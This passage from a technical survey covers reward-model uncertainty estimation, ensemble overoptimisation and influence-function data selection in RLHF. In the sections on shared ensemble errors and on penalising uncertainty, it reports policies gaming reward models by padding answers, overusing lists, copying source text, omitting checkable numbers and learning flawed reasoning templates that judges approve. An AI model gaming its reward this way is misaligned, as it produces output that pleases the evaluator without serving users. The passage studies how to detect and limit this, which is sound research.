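and in the table the covariance cancels the other two terms exactly. *RewardUQ* puts bounds on a preference probability by combining the highest plausible score of one response with the lowest plausible score of the other, which leaves the covariance out. With bounds two standard deviations wide, the three members in the table would give A a chance of winning anywhere between 0.0006 and 0.9998.

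The constants also spoil some ways of combining an ensemble. An average of the members' scores still ranks A and B correctly. But a rule that takes the lowest score would use member 3 for both responses, merely because its constant is the lowest. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this by adding a small penalty to the training loss,

η ( r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l) )²

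where η is a small positive number. The penalty pulls the two scores of a pair towards a sum of zero and leaves their difference free. In the example, it would move every member towards (0.25, −0.25), and the spurious variance would vanish. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and describes it as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. For choosing pairs to label, a simpler precaution is to compute the variance of p_k directly, because the constants have already cancelled.

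### Ways to estimate uncertainty, and their costs

Most estimators produce K different scores r_1 to r_K for a response and report their average r̄ with the standard deviation

u = √( Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) )

They differ mainly in how they obtain K different scores and how much computation that takes.

The most direct method is to train a **full ensemble** of K complete reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five on identical data, changing only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. Gleave and Irving also varied the data, randomly giving each example a weight of 0 or 2 for each member. An ensemble needs K times as much memory as one model, and K times as much compute for training and scoring. Five models of 7 billion parameters take about 70 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, not counting the policy.

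Small ensembles also give poor estimates of variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, put the typical relative error in a variance estimated from K members at √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71 per cent for five members and 32 per cent for twenty. Averaging the members' parameters into a single model avoids scoring each response with every member, but it also removes the disagreement between members that the variance measures.

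**Low-rank adapters.** Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning cheaper by leaving the original weights alone and learning a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, the adapted matrix is

W + (α/r) · B · A

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Only A and B change during training. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, they hold about 131,000 numbers, against 16.8 million in W. An ensemble therefore needs one copy of the large network and K small sets of adapters. *RewardUQ* used eight adapters of rank 16. Scoring saves much less than storage, because each adapter changes the computation inside the network, and every response has to pass through it K times.

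**Many small heads.** The network turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers z, called an embedding, and a final part called the head turns z into a score. The members of an ensemble can share one network and have K separate heads, so each response passes through the network only once. *RewardUQ* froze the network and trained 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the 20 heads have about 11 million parameters in total.

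Heads that learn from the same embeddings and labels tend to become alike. One countermeasure penalises each head for moving away from its random starting parameters. Another, the randomised prior, gives each head a fixed random function g_k that training never changes:

r_k(x, y) = f_k(z) + g_k(z)

Training changes only f_k. Where there are many labels, f_k learns to compensate for g_k and the heads agree, but where there are few, the scores still reflect the differences between the random functions. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) adds such functions to a reward model that takes images as well as text, and explains that each head then learns a correction to a different starting function. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of small heads on a 9-billion-parameter model, in a system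 that matched ordinary RLHF with a tenth of the labels. However, *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), which studies similar estimates in reinforcement learning generally, finds that existing implementations are brittle across environments.

**Dropout** switches off a random subset of a network's internal values. *RewardUQ* applies it just before the output layer of a model trained with DPO. This model's implicit reward for a response is the log of the ratio between the probability it assigns to the response and the probability a reference model assigns. Twenty random subsets give twenty rewards, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate. Only the output layer has to run repeatedly, but the method also needs the reference model, and the spread is not guaranteed to match what the model has failed to learn.

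**Bayesian last layer.** If the head is linear, so that r(x, y) = θᵀz, a formula can replace the ensemble. The method starts from a bell-shaped distribution over θ, updates it with the labelled pairs, and approximates the result by another bell curve. *RewardUQ* uses

H = λI + Σ (z_w − z_l)(z_w − z_l)ᵀ and u = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z )

where z_w and z_l are the embeddings of the winning and losing responses, the sum runs over all labelled pairs, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the starting distribution. For the uncertainty in A's lead over B, the difference z_A − z_B replaces z, and any constant cancels.

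Suppose the embedding has two features and λ = 1, and annotators have labelled 100 pairs that differ by one unit in feature one and not at all in feature two. The standard deviation of the lead is √(1/101), or about 0.10, for a new pair that differs in the same way, and 1.0 for a new pair that differs by one unit in feature two only. The formula therefore gives high uncertainty to comparisons unlike any that annotators have made. Scoring takes one pass through the network and a number of multiplications proportional to the square of the embedding's length.

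The full version of H gives more weight to pairs to which the model assigns similar rewards. *RewardUQ* drops the weights because they would require recomputing the whole sum whenever θ changed. In the simplified version, u depends on which pairs people have labelled but not on the labels themselves.

**Quantiles and calibrated intervals.** Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train one model to predict several quantiles of a response's rating. The loss for the quantile at level q is

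q · max(0, e) + (1 − q) · max(0, −e), where e = rating − prediction

At q = 0.9, a prediction one point too low adds 0.9 to the loss and a prediction one point too high adds 0.1, so the loss is lowest at the value that 90 per cent of ratings fall below. Neighbouring quantiles divide the rating scale into bands. On held-out data, the researchers start from the narrowest block of adjacent bands and count how many bands they need to cover each true rating. They then choose the number that is enough for 90 per cent of the ratings. The uncertainty of a new response is the width of its block.

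Predicting an interval takes one pass per response, but it requires ratings on a scale rather than comparisons alone. The interval also mixes uncertainty from disagreement among raters with uncertainty from too little training data. If people's ratings of a certain kind of joke range from 1 to 5, a well-trained model will give those jokes a wide interval however many ratings it was trained on. The wide interval may justify giving the score less weight in training, but it is a poor reason to buy another label.

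| Estimator | What has to be trained | Work to score one response |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | K complete models | K full passes |
| LoRA ensemble | K sets of adapters | K full passes |
| Small heads | K small networks | One full pass, K small ones |
| Dropout with DPO | One policy | One pass each through policy and reference, K output layers |
| Bayesian last layer | One linear head | One full pass, one matrix product |
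| Calibrated quantiles | One model with several outputs | One full pass |

### How well the estimates predict errors

An uncertainty estimate helps in choosing samples to label if it is high where the reward model is wrong. Gleave and Irving tested whether ensembles give such estimates. They trained a reward model on a full set of human comparisons of summaries and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities, so they knew the label noise exactly. For each pair of summaries, they compared the variance of the ensemble members' probabilities with the ensemble's error.

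The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13 per cent of the variation in error. Yet the ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that responses with a predicted 70 per cent chance of winning won about 70 per cent of the time. Good average calibration is therefore weak evidence that an estimator can find individual mistakes. Gleave and Irving attribute the weak correlation to all the members starting from the same pretrained network. They studied only summarisation, with language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

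*RewardUQ* is a broader and more recent comparison of small heads, LoRA ensembles, dropout and the Bayesian last layer. The researchers trained reward models on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. They started from either Qwen 3, a general language model in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or Skywork-Reward-V2, which is Qwen 3 trained further on about 26 million preference pairs.

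To compare the methods, they called a prediction confident if the score intervals of the two responses did not overlap, and combined confidence with accuracy in one number:

score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident predictions in each group. If a model ranks 80 pairs correctly and 20 incorrectly, and is confident about 40 of the correct rankings and 4 of the incorrect ones, it scores 40/84 − 4/36 = 0.37.

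No estimator was best in every setting. The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most of them, but scored below small heads when the training data came from UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of estimator. Small heads and the Bayesian layer did much better on Skywork than on plain Qwen 3, where they did worse than LoRA and dropout. This makes sense, because the heads can use only what the frozen embedding contains, while LoRA and dropout with DPO also adapt the network. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work, which started from general language models, could have done better with a model already tuned for reward modelling. The gain may come as much from the 26 million extra pairs as from better uncertainty estimates, since accuracy also rose.

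The methods differed less in calibration. In the two model sizes that *RewardUQ* examines closely, predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and the error in the bounds was below 0.01. A low bound error is easy to achieve because the measure counts only cases in which the truth falls outside the bounds, so bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair would give an error of zero. Larger models brought smaller improvements than their accuracy would suggest, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

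Pan and colleagues used a different test. They ranked the responses in a test set by uncertainty, kept the least uncertain half, and measured how well the model predicted that half's ratings. For the baseline, they kept a random half. The table gives R², the share of variation in the ratings that the predictions explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
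| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Full ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best other method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Calibrated quantiles | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

Quantiles came first on all three datasets, but only narrowly on two of them. A method can also do well on this test by keeping easy responses. On HelpSteer, the half of the responses that dropout kept had a squared error 28 per cent lower than a random half, but R² was almost the same, which means that the ratings in the kept half varied less.

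Neither 2026 comparison measures uncertainty on responses from a policy trained against the reward model. *RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to keep the quality of the estimates separate from the behaviour of the training algorithm. Pan and colleagues report only offline tests and warn that a severe shift in the responses could make their intervals unreliable. Their 90 per cent guarantee assumes that new responses resemble the held-out ones, but policy optimisation makes them differ.

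### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement can reveal a mistake only if some members do not make it. Write the score of member k as the true reward plus a shared error b and an individual error e_k:

r_k = r* + b + e_k

The variance between ensemble members depends only on their individual errors, so it is the same whether their shared error, b, is 0 or 10. If the individual errors are independent, with variance s², the average of K members has an expected squared error of b² + s²/K. With b = 1 and s = 1, that is 2.0 for one member, 1.2 for five and 1.01 for a hundred.

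Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task to produce reward models for RLHF. On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models for a given task and size typically had accuracies within about a percentage point of one another. Their scores diverged on optimised responses, and diverged more if the models came from different pretraining runs. When used to pick the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs chose different ones more than half the time.

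Ensembles built from different pretraining runs were therefore more robust. When an ensemble of five separately pretrained 3-billion-parameter models picked the best of several summaries, a larger reward model scored its choice above the SFT model's summary 90 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.3 per cent when the ensemble's members shared a pretraining run and 85.3 per cent for a single reward model. However, pretraining several networks is too expensive for most teams, and the estimators described above that need less compute all rely on a single pretrained network.

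Even when the members of an ensemble came from different pretraining runs, the policy still found exploits that all of them rewarded. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be false.

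Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but underestimate it far from that boundary, where all the members extend the same pattern in the same direction. For example, a slight preference for longer summaries in the data becomes a strong preference for very long ones. They expect dropout and networks with randomised priors to have the same weakness. With a Bayesian last layer, uncertainty does grow with distance from the training data, but only as measured in the embedding. If the network represents a padded answer much like a thorough one, the formula will give the padded answer low uncertainty.

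Later work has confirmed that ensembles don't correct errors their members share. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that a policy optimised against the average of n independently drawn reward models converges, at a rate of 1/√n, to the policy optimised against their expected score. If that expected score equals the true reward, the effect of the models' errors disappears in the limit of large n. If it contains a shared bias, adding models only brings the policy closer to the biased result. They also show that the harm from reward errors grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise finds that disagreement gives information about individual judges' errors but none about an error they all share.

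Using different language models as judges may not help either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on school mathematics with several models judging its solutions. The reward was smoother than with a single judge, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy fell. The policy had again learned templates for faulty reasoning that most of the judges approved.

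Errors shared by all ensemble members are the worst ones to miss when choosing samples to label. An exploit that every member rewards gets a high score and low uncertainty, so a rule based on disagreement alone would never select it for labelling.

### Lowering the reward or asking for a label

When a reward model's score is uncertain, a team can either lower the reward, so that the policy avoids similar responses, or ask a person whether the response is good.

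Coste and colleagues tested the first option with ensembles of five. They compared the average of the members' scores with two more cautious rules, the lowest score and the average minus a multiple of the variance:

reward = r̄ − c · (1/K) Σ (r_k − r̄)²

The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, most of the reward models had 44 million, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters provided the gold score. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30 per cent over a single reward model, and by about 75 per cent when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Both cautious rules prevented overoptimisation, but the plain average did not when the labels were noisy.

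With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it on their own. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large. Ensembles of three members did noticeably worse than ensembles of four, and adding a fifth member helped little.

Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference data, got less encouraging results. The rules performed similarly, the plain average was usually at or near the top, and taking the lowest score generally did worse than the alternatives. The two studies also define success differently. Coste and colleagues treat the gold model's score as the truth, so a habit that raises that score counts as quality, while Eisenstein and colleagues looked for habits that departed from what people had preferred.

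Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are versions of one formula. If an adversary may shift the distribution of plausible scores downwards but pays a price for doing so, the reward becomes

reward = −τ log( (1/K) Σ exp(−r_k / τ) )

where τ sets the price. They use the strength of the KL penalty for τ, though they note that the two need not be equal. A very large τ gives the average and a very small one gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the average minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is the variance rule with c = 1/(2τ).

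Suppose eight of ten members give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The average is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| τ | Full formula | Average minus variance/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.60 |

At τ = 0.1, the variance rule gives a reward far below the score of any member. With a KL penalty of 0.01, it would set c to 50, while Coste and colleagues used c = 0.1 in one of their PPO experiments. The paper that derives the rule is purely theoretical, and it suggests that hand-tuned values of c may compensate for poorly calibrated variances. Tuning c looks safer than deriving it until someone tests the rule in training.

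Pan and colleagues reduce a response's influence on training instead of its score. Their method modifies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces each according to how far its score lies above the group's average, in standard deviations. In their illustration, a padded answer to a request for a brief tip scores 20 and a good one scores 8. The group's average is 9, so the algorithm discourages the good answer slightly (−0.15) and reinforces the padded one strongly (+1.66). Their method multiplies each figure by

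signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this response)

where the noise variance comes from the width of the response's interval. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the signal, the weight is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The example shows how the method should work, but there are no training results yet to show that it does.

Penalising uncertainty requires no annotators and takes effect immediately, but it doesn't improve the reward model. The penalty pushes the policy away from unfamiliar responses, good or bad, for as long as the reward model is uncertain about them. Labelling an unfamiliar response can show that it is good, and the policy can then safely produce more like it.

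The two uses also interfere with each other. In the PPO runs with noisy labels, disagreement among the members rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their average, but only by about 20 per cent with the variance penalty. A penalised policy therefore writes fewer of the responses that annotators could most usefully judge. Hahami and colleagues also derive a rule that adds the variance term instead of subtracting it, which draws the policy towards uncertain responses. This rule suits runs meant to collect samples for labelling, but it would be risky in a policy meant for users. Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed throughout and left open whether ensembles help as much when new labels arrive during training.

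A penalty can reasonably respond to any unreliability in a single response's score, including noise, but choosing pairs to label requires an estimate of the epistemic part of the uncertainty in a preference. Even that estimate doesn't show whether a label would be worth its cost. The ensemble members may disagree sharply about a kind of response that the policy almost never writes, and labelling it would do little to improve the policy.

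## Estimating which samples would influence training

Influence estimates predict the effect of a label directly, by approximating how much training on that sample would change the loss on a validation set (samples that the developer picks to represent what the model should get right). Training the model with and without each candidate would measure this effect, but it would take a separate run for every candidate. Approximating the effect with gradients takes much less compute.

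### The effect of one gradient step

Let z be a training sample, which for a reward model is a prompt with two responses and a label, and let z' be a validation sample of the same kind. The gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) contains one number per parameter, showing how fast the loss on z rises as that parameter increases. Stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, moves the parameters the opposite way:

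θ_new − θ = −η ∇ℓ(z; θ)

where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the loss on z' changes by approximately its own gradient times the change in the parameters:

ℓ(z'; θ_new) − ℓ(z'; θ) ≈ ∇ℓ(z'; θ) · (θ_new − θ) = −η ∇ℓ(z'; θ) · ∇ℓ(z; θ)

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A step on z also lowers the loss on z' if the two gradients point in similar directions, raises it if they point in opposite directions, and barely changes it if they are perpendicular.

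For the Bradley-Terry loss, the gradient has a simple form. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the response that won,

∇ℓ(z; θ) = −(1 − p) ( ∇r(x, y_w) − ∇r(x, y_l) )

A label that the model expected, with p near 1, hardly moves the parameters, while a surprising label moves them a lot.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, extended the estimate from one step to a whole training run. Their method, TracIn, adds up the effects of all the steps that used z. Since few teams store the parameters after every step, the practical version uses k saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

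influence(z, z') = Σ η_i ∇ℓ(z'; θ_i) · ∇ℓ(z; θ_i)

Without the minus sign, a positive score means that z lowers the validation loss. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the first-order estimate correlated at 0.978 with the actual change in loss at each step. The checkpoint version is cruder, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that relying on a few selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. Garima and colleagues got better results from checkpoints saved while the loss was falling quickly, because gradients become small once the loss levels off.

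The formula can also score a sample the model has never trained on, by assuming the model had trained on it at each checkpoint. A method for choosing new samples must be able to score such samples.

### Adam, cosines and random projection

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) developed the best-known adaptation to language models, *LESS*. They wanted to select the 5 per cent of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples that would most improve a model on a target task, given only a few examples of that task. They changed the formula in three ways.

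The first change allows for the optimiser. Language models usually train with Adam, which doesn't follow the raw gradient. It keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves each parameter in proportion to

Γ = m / √(v + ε)

where ε is a small constant. The update Γ(z) therefore replaces the training gradient in the formula. But m and v depend on earlier training data, which is exactly what the selection is supposed to decide. Xia and colleagues break the circle with a short warm-up run on a random 5 per cent of the data, which supplies the checkpoints and the running averages.

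They also replaced the inner product with the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, that is, the inner product divided by both their lengths:

influence(z, z') = Σ η_i cos( ∇ℓ(z'; θ_i), Γ(z; θ_i) )

An inner product of gradients favours short examples merely because their gradients tend to be larger. In instruction tuning, the loss on an example is an average over its tokens (words or word fragments), and averaging over more tokens tends to make the gradient smaller.

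Suppose the validation gradient is (1, 0) and two training samples have gradients (0.2, 0) and (3, 4). The inner product measures how far one ordinary gradient step would lower the validation loss. It is 0.2 for the first sample and 3 for the second, so the second looks 15 times as useful. But the second gradient has a length of 5, so its cosine is 3/5 = 0.6, while the first sample's cosine is 1. The second sample has the lower cosine because the larger component of its gradient is perpendicular to the validation gradient.

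The last change saves memory. Training only low-rank adapters reduces the gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model to less than 2 per cent of its full size, which can still mean tens of millions of numbers per example. Xia and colleagues multiply each gradient by a fixed matrix of random +1s and −1s, which compresses it to 8,192 numbers, each a sum of the original entries with random signs. When two compressed gradients are multiplied together, the products of different entries cancel on average and the products of matching entries remain, so the compression approximately preserves the inner product. With 8,192 numbers, the typical error in a cosine is between 0.01 and 0.02. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU and storing them took 17.7 gigabytes, but ranking the examples for a new task then took less than a minute.

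The table gives accuracy for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on three benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), TydiQA (questions in several languages) and BBH (reasoning).

| Benchmark | Random 5% | Chosen by inner product | Chosen by cosine | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.3 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| TydiQA | 52.7 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 37.4 | 41.5 | 43.2 |

Nearly all the gain over random selection comes from comparing gradients by cosine similarity instead of inner product. For BBH, the examples chosen by inner product were less than a fifth as long as random ones, and training on them gave worse results. Accounting for the Adam optimiser mattered less, raising average accuracy from 49.7 to 50.5 per cent in a separate test where the warm-up used all the data. The warm-up was essential, because selecting data with gradients from the untuned model worked no better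 than random selection.

The argument for the cosine is weaker for reward models. A Bradley-Terry loss uses one score per response, so it does not shrink the gradients of long responses by averaging over tokens. With plain gradients, the cosine also discards the factor 1 − p, the probability that the model gives to the opposite of the labelled ranking. A pair that the reward model already ranks correctly with 99 per cent confidence then scores as high as an equally relevant pair that it ranks wrongly. Teams should compare the cosine with the inner product before using it for preference data.

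Both versions also assume that the influence of a group of samples is the sum of their individual influences. Two copies of one sample get the same high score, although the second copy changes the model much less than the first. The top of the ranking may therefore be full of near-duplicates.

### Influence functions and the Hessian

TracIn estimates a sample's influence by following the steps of a training run. Influence functions, an older family of estimates, instead estimate how the fully trained parameters would change if one sample were given slightly more weight. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them from statistics to deep learning.

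At the minimum of the training loss, the average gradient is zero. Giving sample z a small extra weight w adds w∇ℓ(z) to that gradient, and the parameters have to shift by some amount δ to bring it back to zero. The gradient changes by about Hδ when the parameters shift by δ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Solving Hδ + w∇ℓ(z) = 0 gives δ = −w H⁻¹∇ℓ(z), so the validation loss changes by

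−w ∇ℓ(z')ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

This is the first-order estimate with the inverse Hessian inserted between the two gradients. The Hessian measures curvature, or how sharply the training loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum in each direction. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points. A new sample can barely move the parameters in directions that many existing samples already constrain.

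An influence function takes some account of how much labelled data already covers each feature, which gradient similarity ignores. The earlier example of the Bayesian last layer, with its 100 labelled pairs that differ only in feature one, shows this. Its simplified matrix has 101 and 1 on the diagonal. Suppose a validation pair differs by one unit in both features, candidate A by one unit in feature one only, and candidate B by one unit in feature two only. If the reward model is equally confident about both candidates, their gradients have the same inner product with the validation gradient, so gradient similarity scores them equally. An influence function also divides by the curvature, which leaves A with 1/101 of B's influence.

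The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex (bowl-shaped) loss. Reward models built on language models satisfy neither condition. In practice, researchers add a damping term λ to the diagonal of the Hessian, which keeps it invertible and limits the effect of directions with little curvature.

### Making the inverse Hessian affordable

The full Hessian of an 8-billion-parameter reward model would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Several shortcuts make it possible to estimate influence without computing the full matrix. One is to take derivatives only with respect to the adapter parameters, which reduces the number of parameters to a few million or tens of millions.

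Koh and Liang also avoid inverting the matrix H. They solve Hs = ∇ℓ(z') for the vector s with an iterative method such as conjugate gradients, which needs only products of H with a vector. Computing each training sample's contribution to such a product takes about as much compute as an ordinary gradient. Once s is known for the validation set, scoring each candidate takes one gradient and one inner product.

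Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use a closed formula called DataInf instead:

H⁻¹ ≈ (1 / nλ) Σ ( I − v vᵀ / (λ + vᵀv) )

Here v is the gradient of one of the n training pairs. The exact calculation averages the matrices of all the pairs and then inverts the result. DataInf instead inverts each pair's matrix separately, which can be done exactly, and then averages the inverses. This leaves only inner products between gradients to compute. The worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. Nobody can check the true error on a large model, because computing the exact answer takes too much compute.

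Min and colleagues then compress each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. For 100,000 preference pairs, this reduces storage from 16 terabytes to about 26 gigabytes. Compression took 11.1 hours and computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf alone. The compressed version found biased labels about as well as the original.

### Finding biased preference labels

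Min and colleagues used these scores to look for two faults in human feedback, a preference for long responses and one for sycophantic responses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 15,000 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset about helpfulness. For the length experiment, they flipped 6.56 per cent of the labels to favour the longer response. For the sycophancy experiment, they flipped 4.17 per cent to favour the response that two language models had rated more sycophantic.

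One validation set contained 2,629 pairs in which the preferred response was the shorter one, and the other contained 171 pairs in which it was the less sycophantic one. A flipped label should therefore have a harmful influence, since it teaches the reward model the opposite of the preference in these pairs.

The researchers measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair scores as more harmful than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.800 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. The best of the simpler scores, the reward model's confidence in the recorded winner, reached 0.616 and 0.585. Many flagged pairs were still false alarms because few labels were wrong. Average precision, the share of flagged pairs that are truly flipped, averaged over possible cut-offs, was only 0.237 for length.

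A test on the original labels is more convincing, because it involved no artificial errors. Four people, two of whom wrote the paper, relabelled pairs without seeing the recorded labels. They disagreed with the recorded label on 47 of the 100 pairs that the length scores ranked as most harmful, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. For sycophancy, the figures were 55 and 33.

The same scores can show annotators where they differ from an expert. In a simulation, a non-expert called Bob labelled 8,218 pairs and an expert called Alice labelled 432. Both judged each response by a weighted sum of the same four ratings, for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but their weights differed. Influence scores based on Alice's pairs were used to split Bob's labels into a helpful half and a harmful half, and a classifier trained to separate the halves gave Bob new weights. His agreement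 with Alice started at about 73 per cent and rose by 15.8 per cent. Replacing influence scores with the distance between his labels and Alice's in the reward model's internal representations made his labelling worse. The simulation assumes that Bob sees the same qualities in a response as Alice, differs only in how much he values them, and can adopt new weights perfectly. Real annotators would find it harder to recognise the qualities an expert sees and to apply new weights exactly.

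### Removing harmful pairs

Better labels should lead to a better reward model, but there is little direct evidence of this. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) ranked about 8,500 pairs of TL;DR summaries by their average influence on 100 validation pairs. They then removed the most harmful pairs and retrained a 1-billion-parameter reward model from scratch. Removing 10 per cent raised accuracy by 1.5 per cent at most. That is about one standard error with 1,000 test pairs, and the paper reports no statistically significant gain. To save computation, they trained the reward model on the summaries without the original posts, so it couldn't have learned to check whether the summaries were accurate.

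Plain gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian, did about as well as random choice at finding harmful pairs, but better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30 per cent of pairs that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30 per cent according to influence functions left it at about 56 per cent. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that harmful pairs lie where the loss curves sharply, because they contradict a pattern that many other pairs support.

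If this holds on other datasets, a team needs the Hessian to clean old labels but could use the less compute-intensive method to find useful new samples. But the result comes from a single small experiment. Neither of these two studies of reward models trained a policy against the improved reward model, so they provide no evidence about overoptimisation.

### The choice of validation set

An influence score is defined only relative to a validation set. When Min and colleagues replaced their set of short preferred responses with one in which the longer response always won, AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, almost exactly what reversing the original ranking would give. Reversing the preference for length in the validation pairs reverses their gradient along any feature related to length, so labels that reward padding appear to help. A team whose own validation labels favour padding would therefore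 select for it, and could not detect the mistake from the scores.

Correcting one bias can also go too far. Starting from the dataset with the artificial length bias, the researchers flipped the 9.84 per cent of labels that seemed most harmful. The reward model's accuracy on pairs with a short winner rose from 49.9 to 64.1 per cent, above the 58.5 per cent it reached with the original human labels. Its accuracy on pairs with a long winner fell from 44.9 to 38.1 per cent. Combined accuracy on the two sets, weighted by size, was below 50 per cent in every version, even with the original labels, so the figures are better evidence that a trade-off exists than of how large it is.

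*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes the related criticism that ordinary influence functions equate high influence with high quality because they treat the validation set as a perfect guide to generalisation.

The source of the validation responses matters as well as their labels. With validation pairs from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, AUC for length bias dropped to 0.620. In RLHF, validation pairs written by the SFT model would favour samples that improve the reward model on responses the policy no longer writes, so a random sample of fresh on-policy pairs is a better choice. It can be small, since detection stopped improving at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy. The team needs separate pairs for testing, because it has already used the validation pairs to select samples.

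When a validation set has several purposes, averaging its gradients can hide the value of a sample that helps greatly with one purpose but slightly harms another. Xia and colleagues score each sample separately on each subtask and keep its highest score.

The choice of loss also matters, because the loss can fall without any ranking changing. For example, raising the probability of a correct ranking from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the Bradley-Terry loss from 0.105 to 0.010. Xia and colleagues also found that a lower validation loss did not always bring higher accuracy, and they note that any differentiable measure can replace the validation loss in the derivation.

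### Influence on the policy

The same mathematics applies to the policy, but it answers a different question.

| | Influence on the reward model | Influence on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters that change | The reward model's | The policy's |
| What training optimises | Fit to preference labels | Reward of the policy's responses |
| What a candidate must have | A preference label | A reward score |
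| Main use | Correcting, removing or choosing labels | Choosing rollouts or prompts for an update |

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-based Online Experience Selection for Effective RLHF*, developed a method called InfOES that scores rollouts during reinforcement learning. In each round, the current policy answers eight validation prompts that represent a goal such as harmlessness. The method then computes the gradient of

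average of log π(y | x) · A(x, y)

where the advantage A is the amount by which a response scored above or below expectation. A step along this gradient makes responses with above-average scores more probable. Each new rollout's influence is the inner product of this gradient with the gradient that the rollout contributes to training. InfOES drops the 15 per cent of rollouts with the lowest influence and updates the policy on the rest. Because it starts afresh in every round, it doesn't have to trace how one update changes the rollouts of the next.

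The researchers tested InfOES with policies of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters and three reinforcement learning algorithms. With PPO, InfOES raised average test reward from 3.04 to 3.21 for the smaller policy and from 3.65 to 3.83 for the larger one. Training needed about 20 per cent fewer steps to match the best result of the standard method. In the one set-up with detailed timings, total time fell from 414 to 367 minutes, including the time spent on the scores.

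Those gains are in the reward model's own score, which also rises during overoptimisation. The reward model was weak, ranking only 46 per cent of RewardBench's difficult chat pairs correctly. GPT-4 also compared the responses with those from other selection methods. For the smaller policy on one dataset, it preferred the InfOES response on 38 of 100 prompts and the random-selection response on 22. It did not compare InfOES with training on every rollout, so the evidence of improvement over standard RLHF comes only from the reward model's score.

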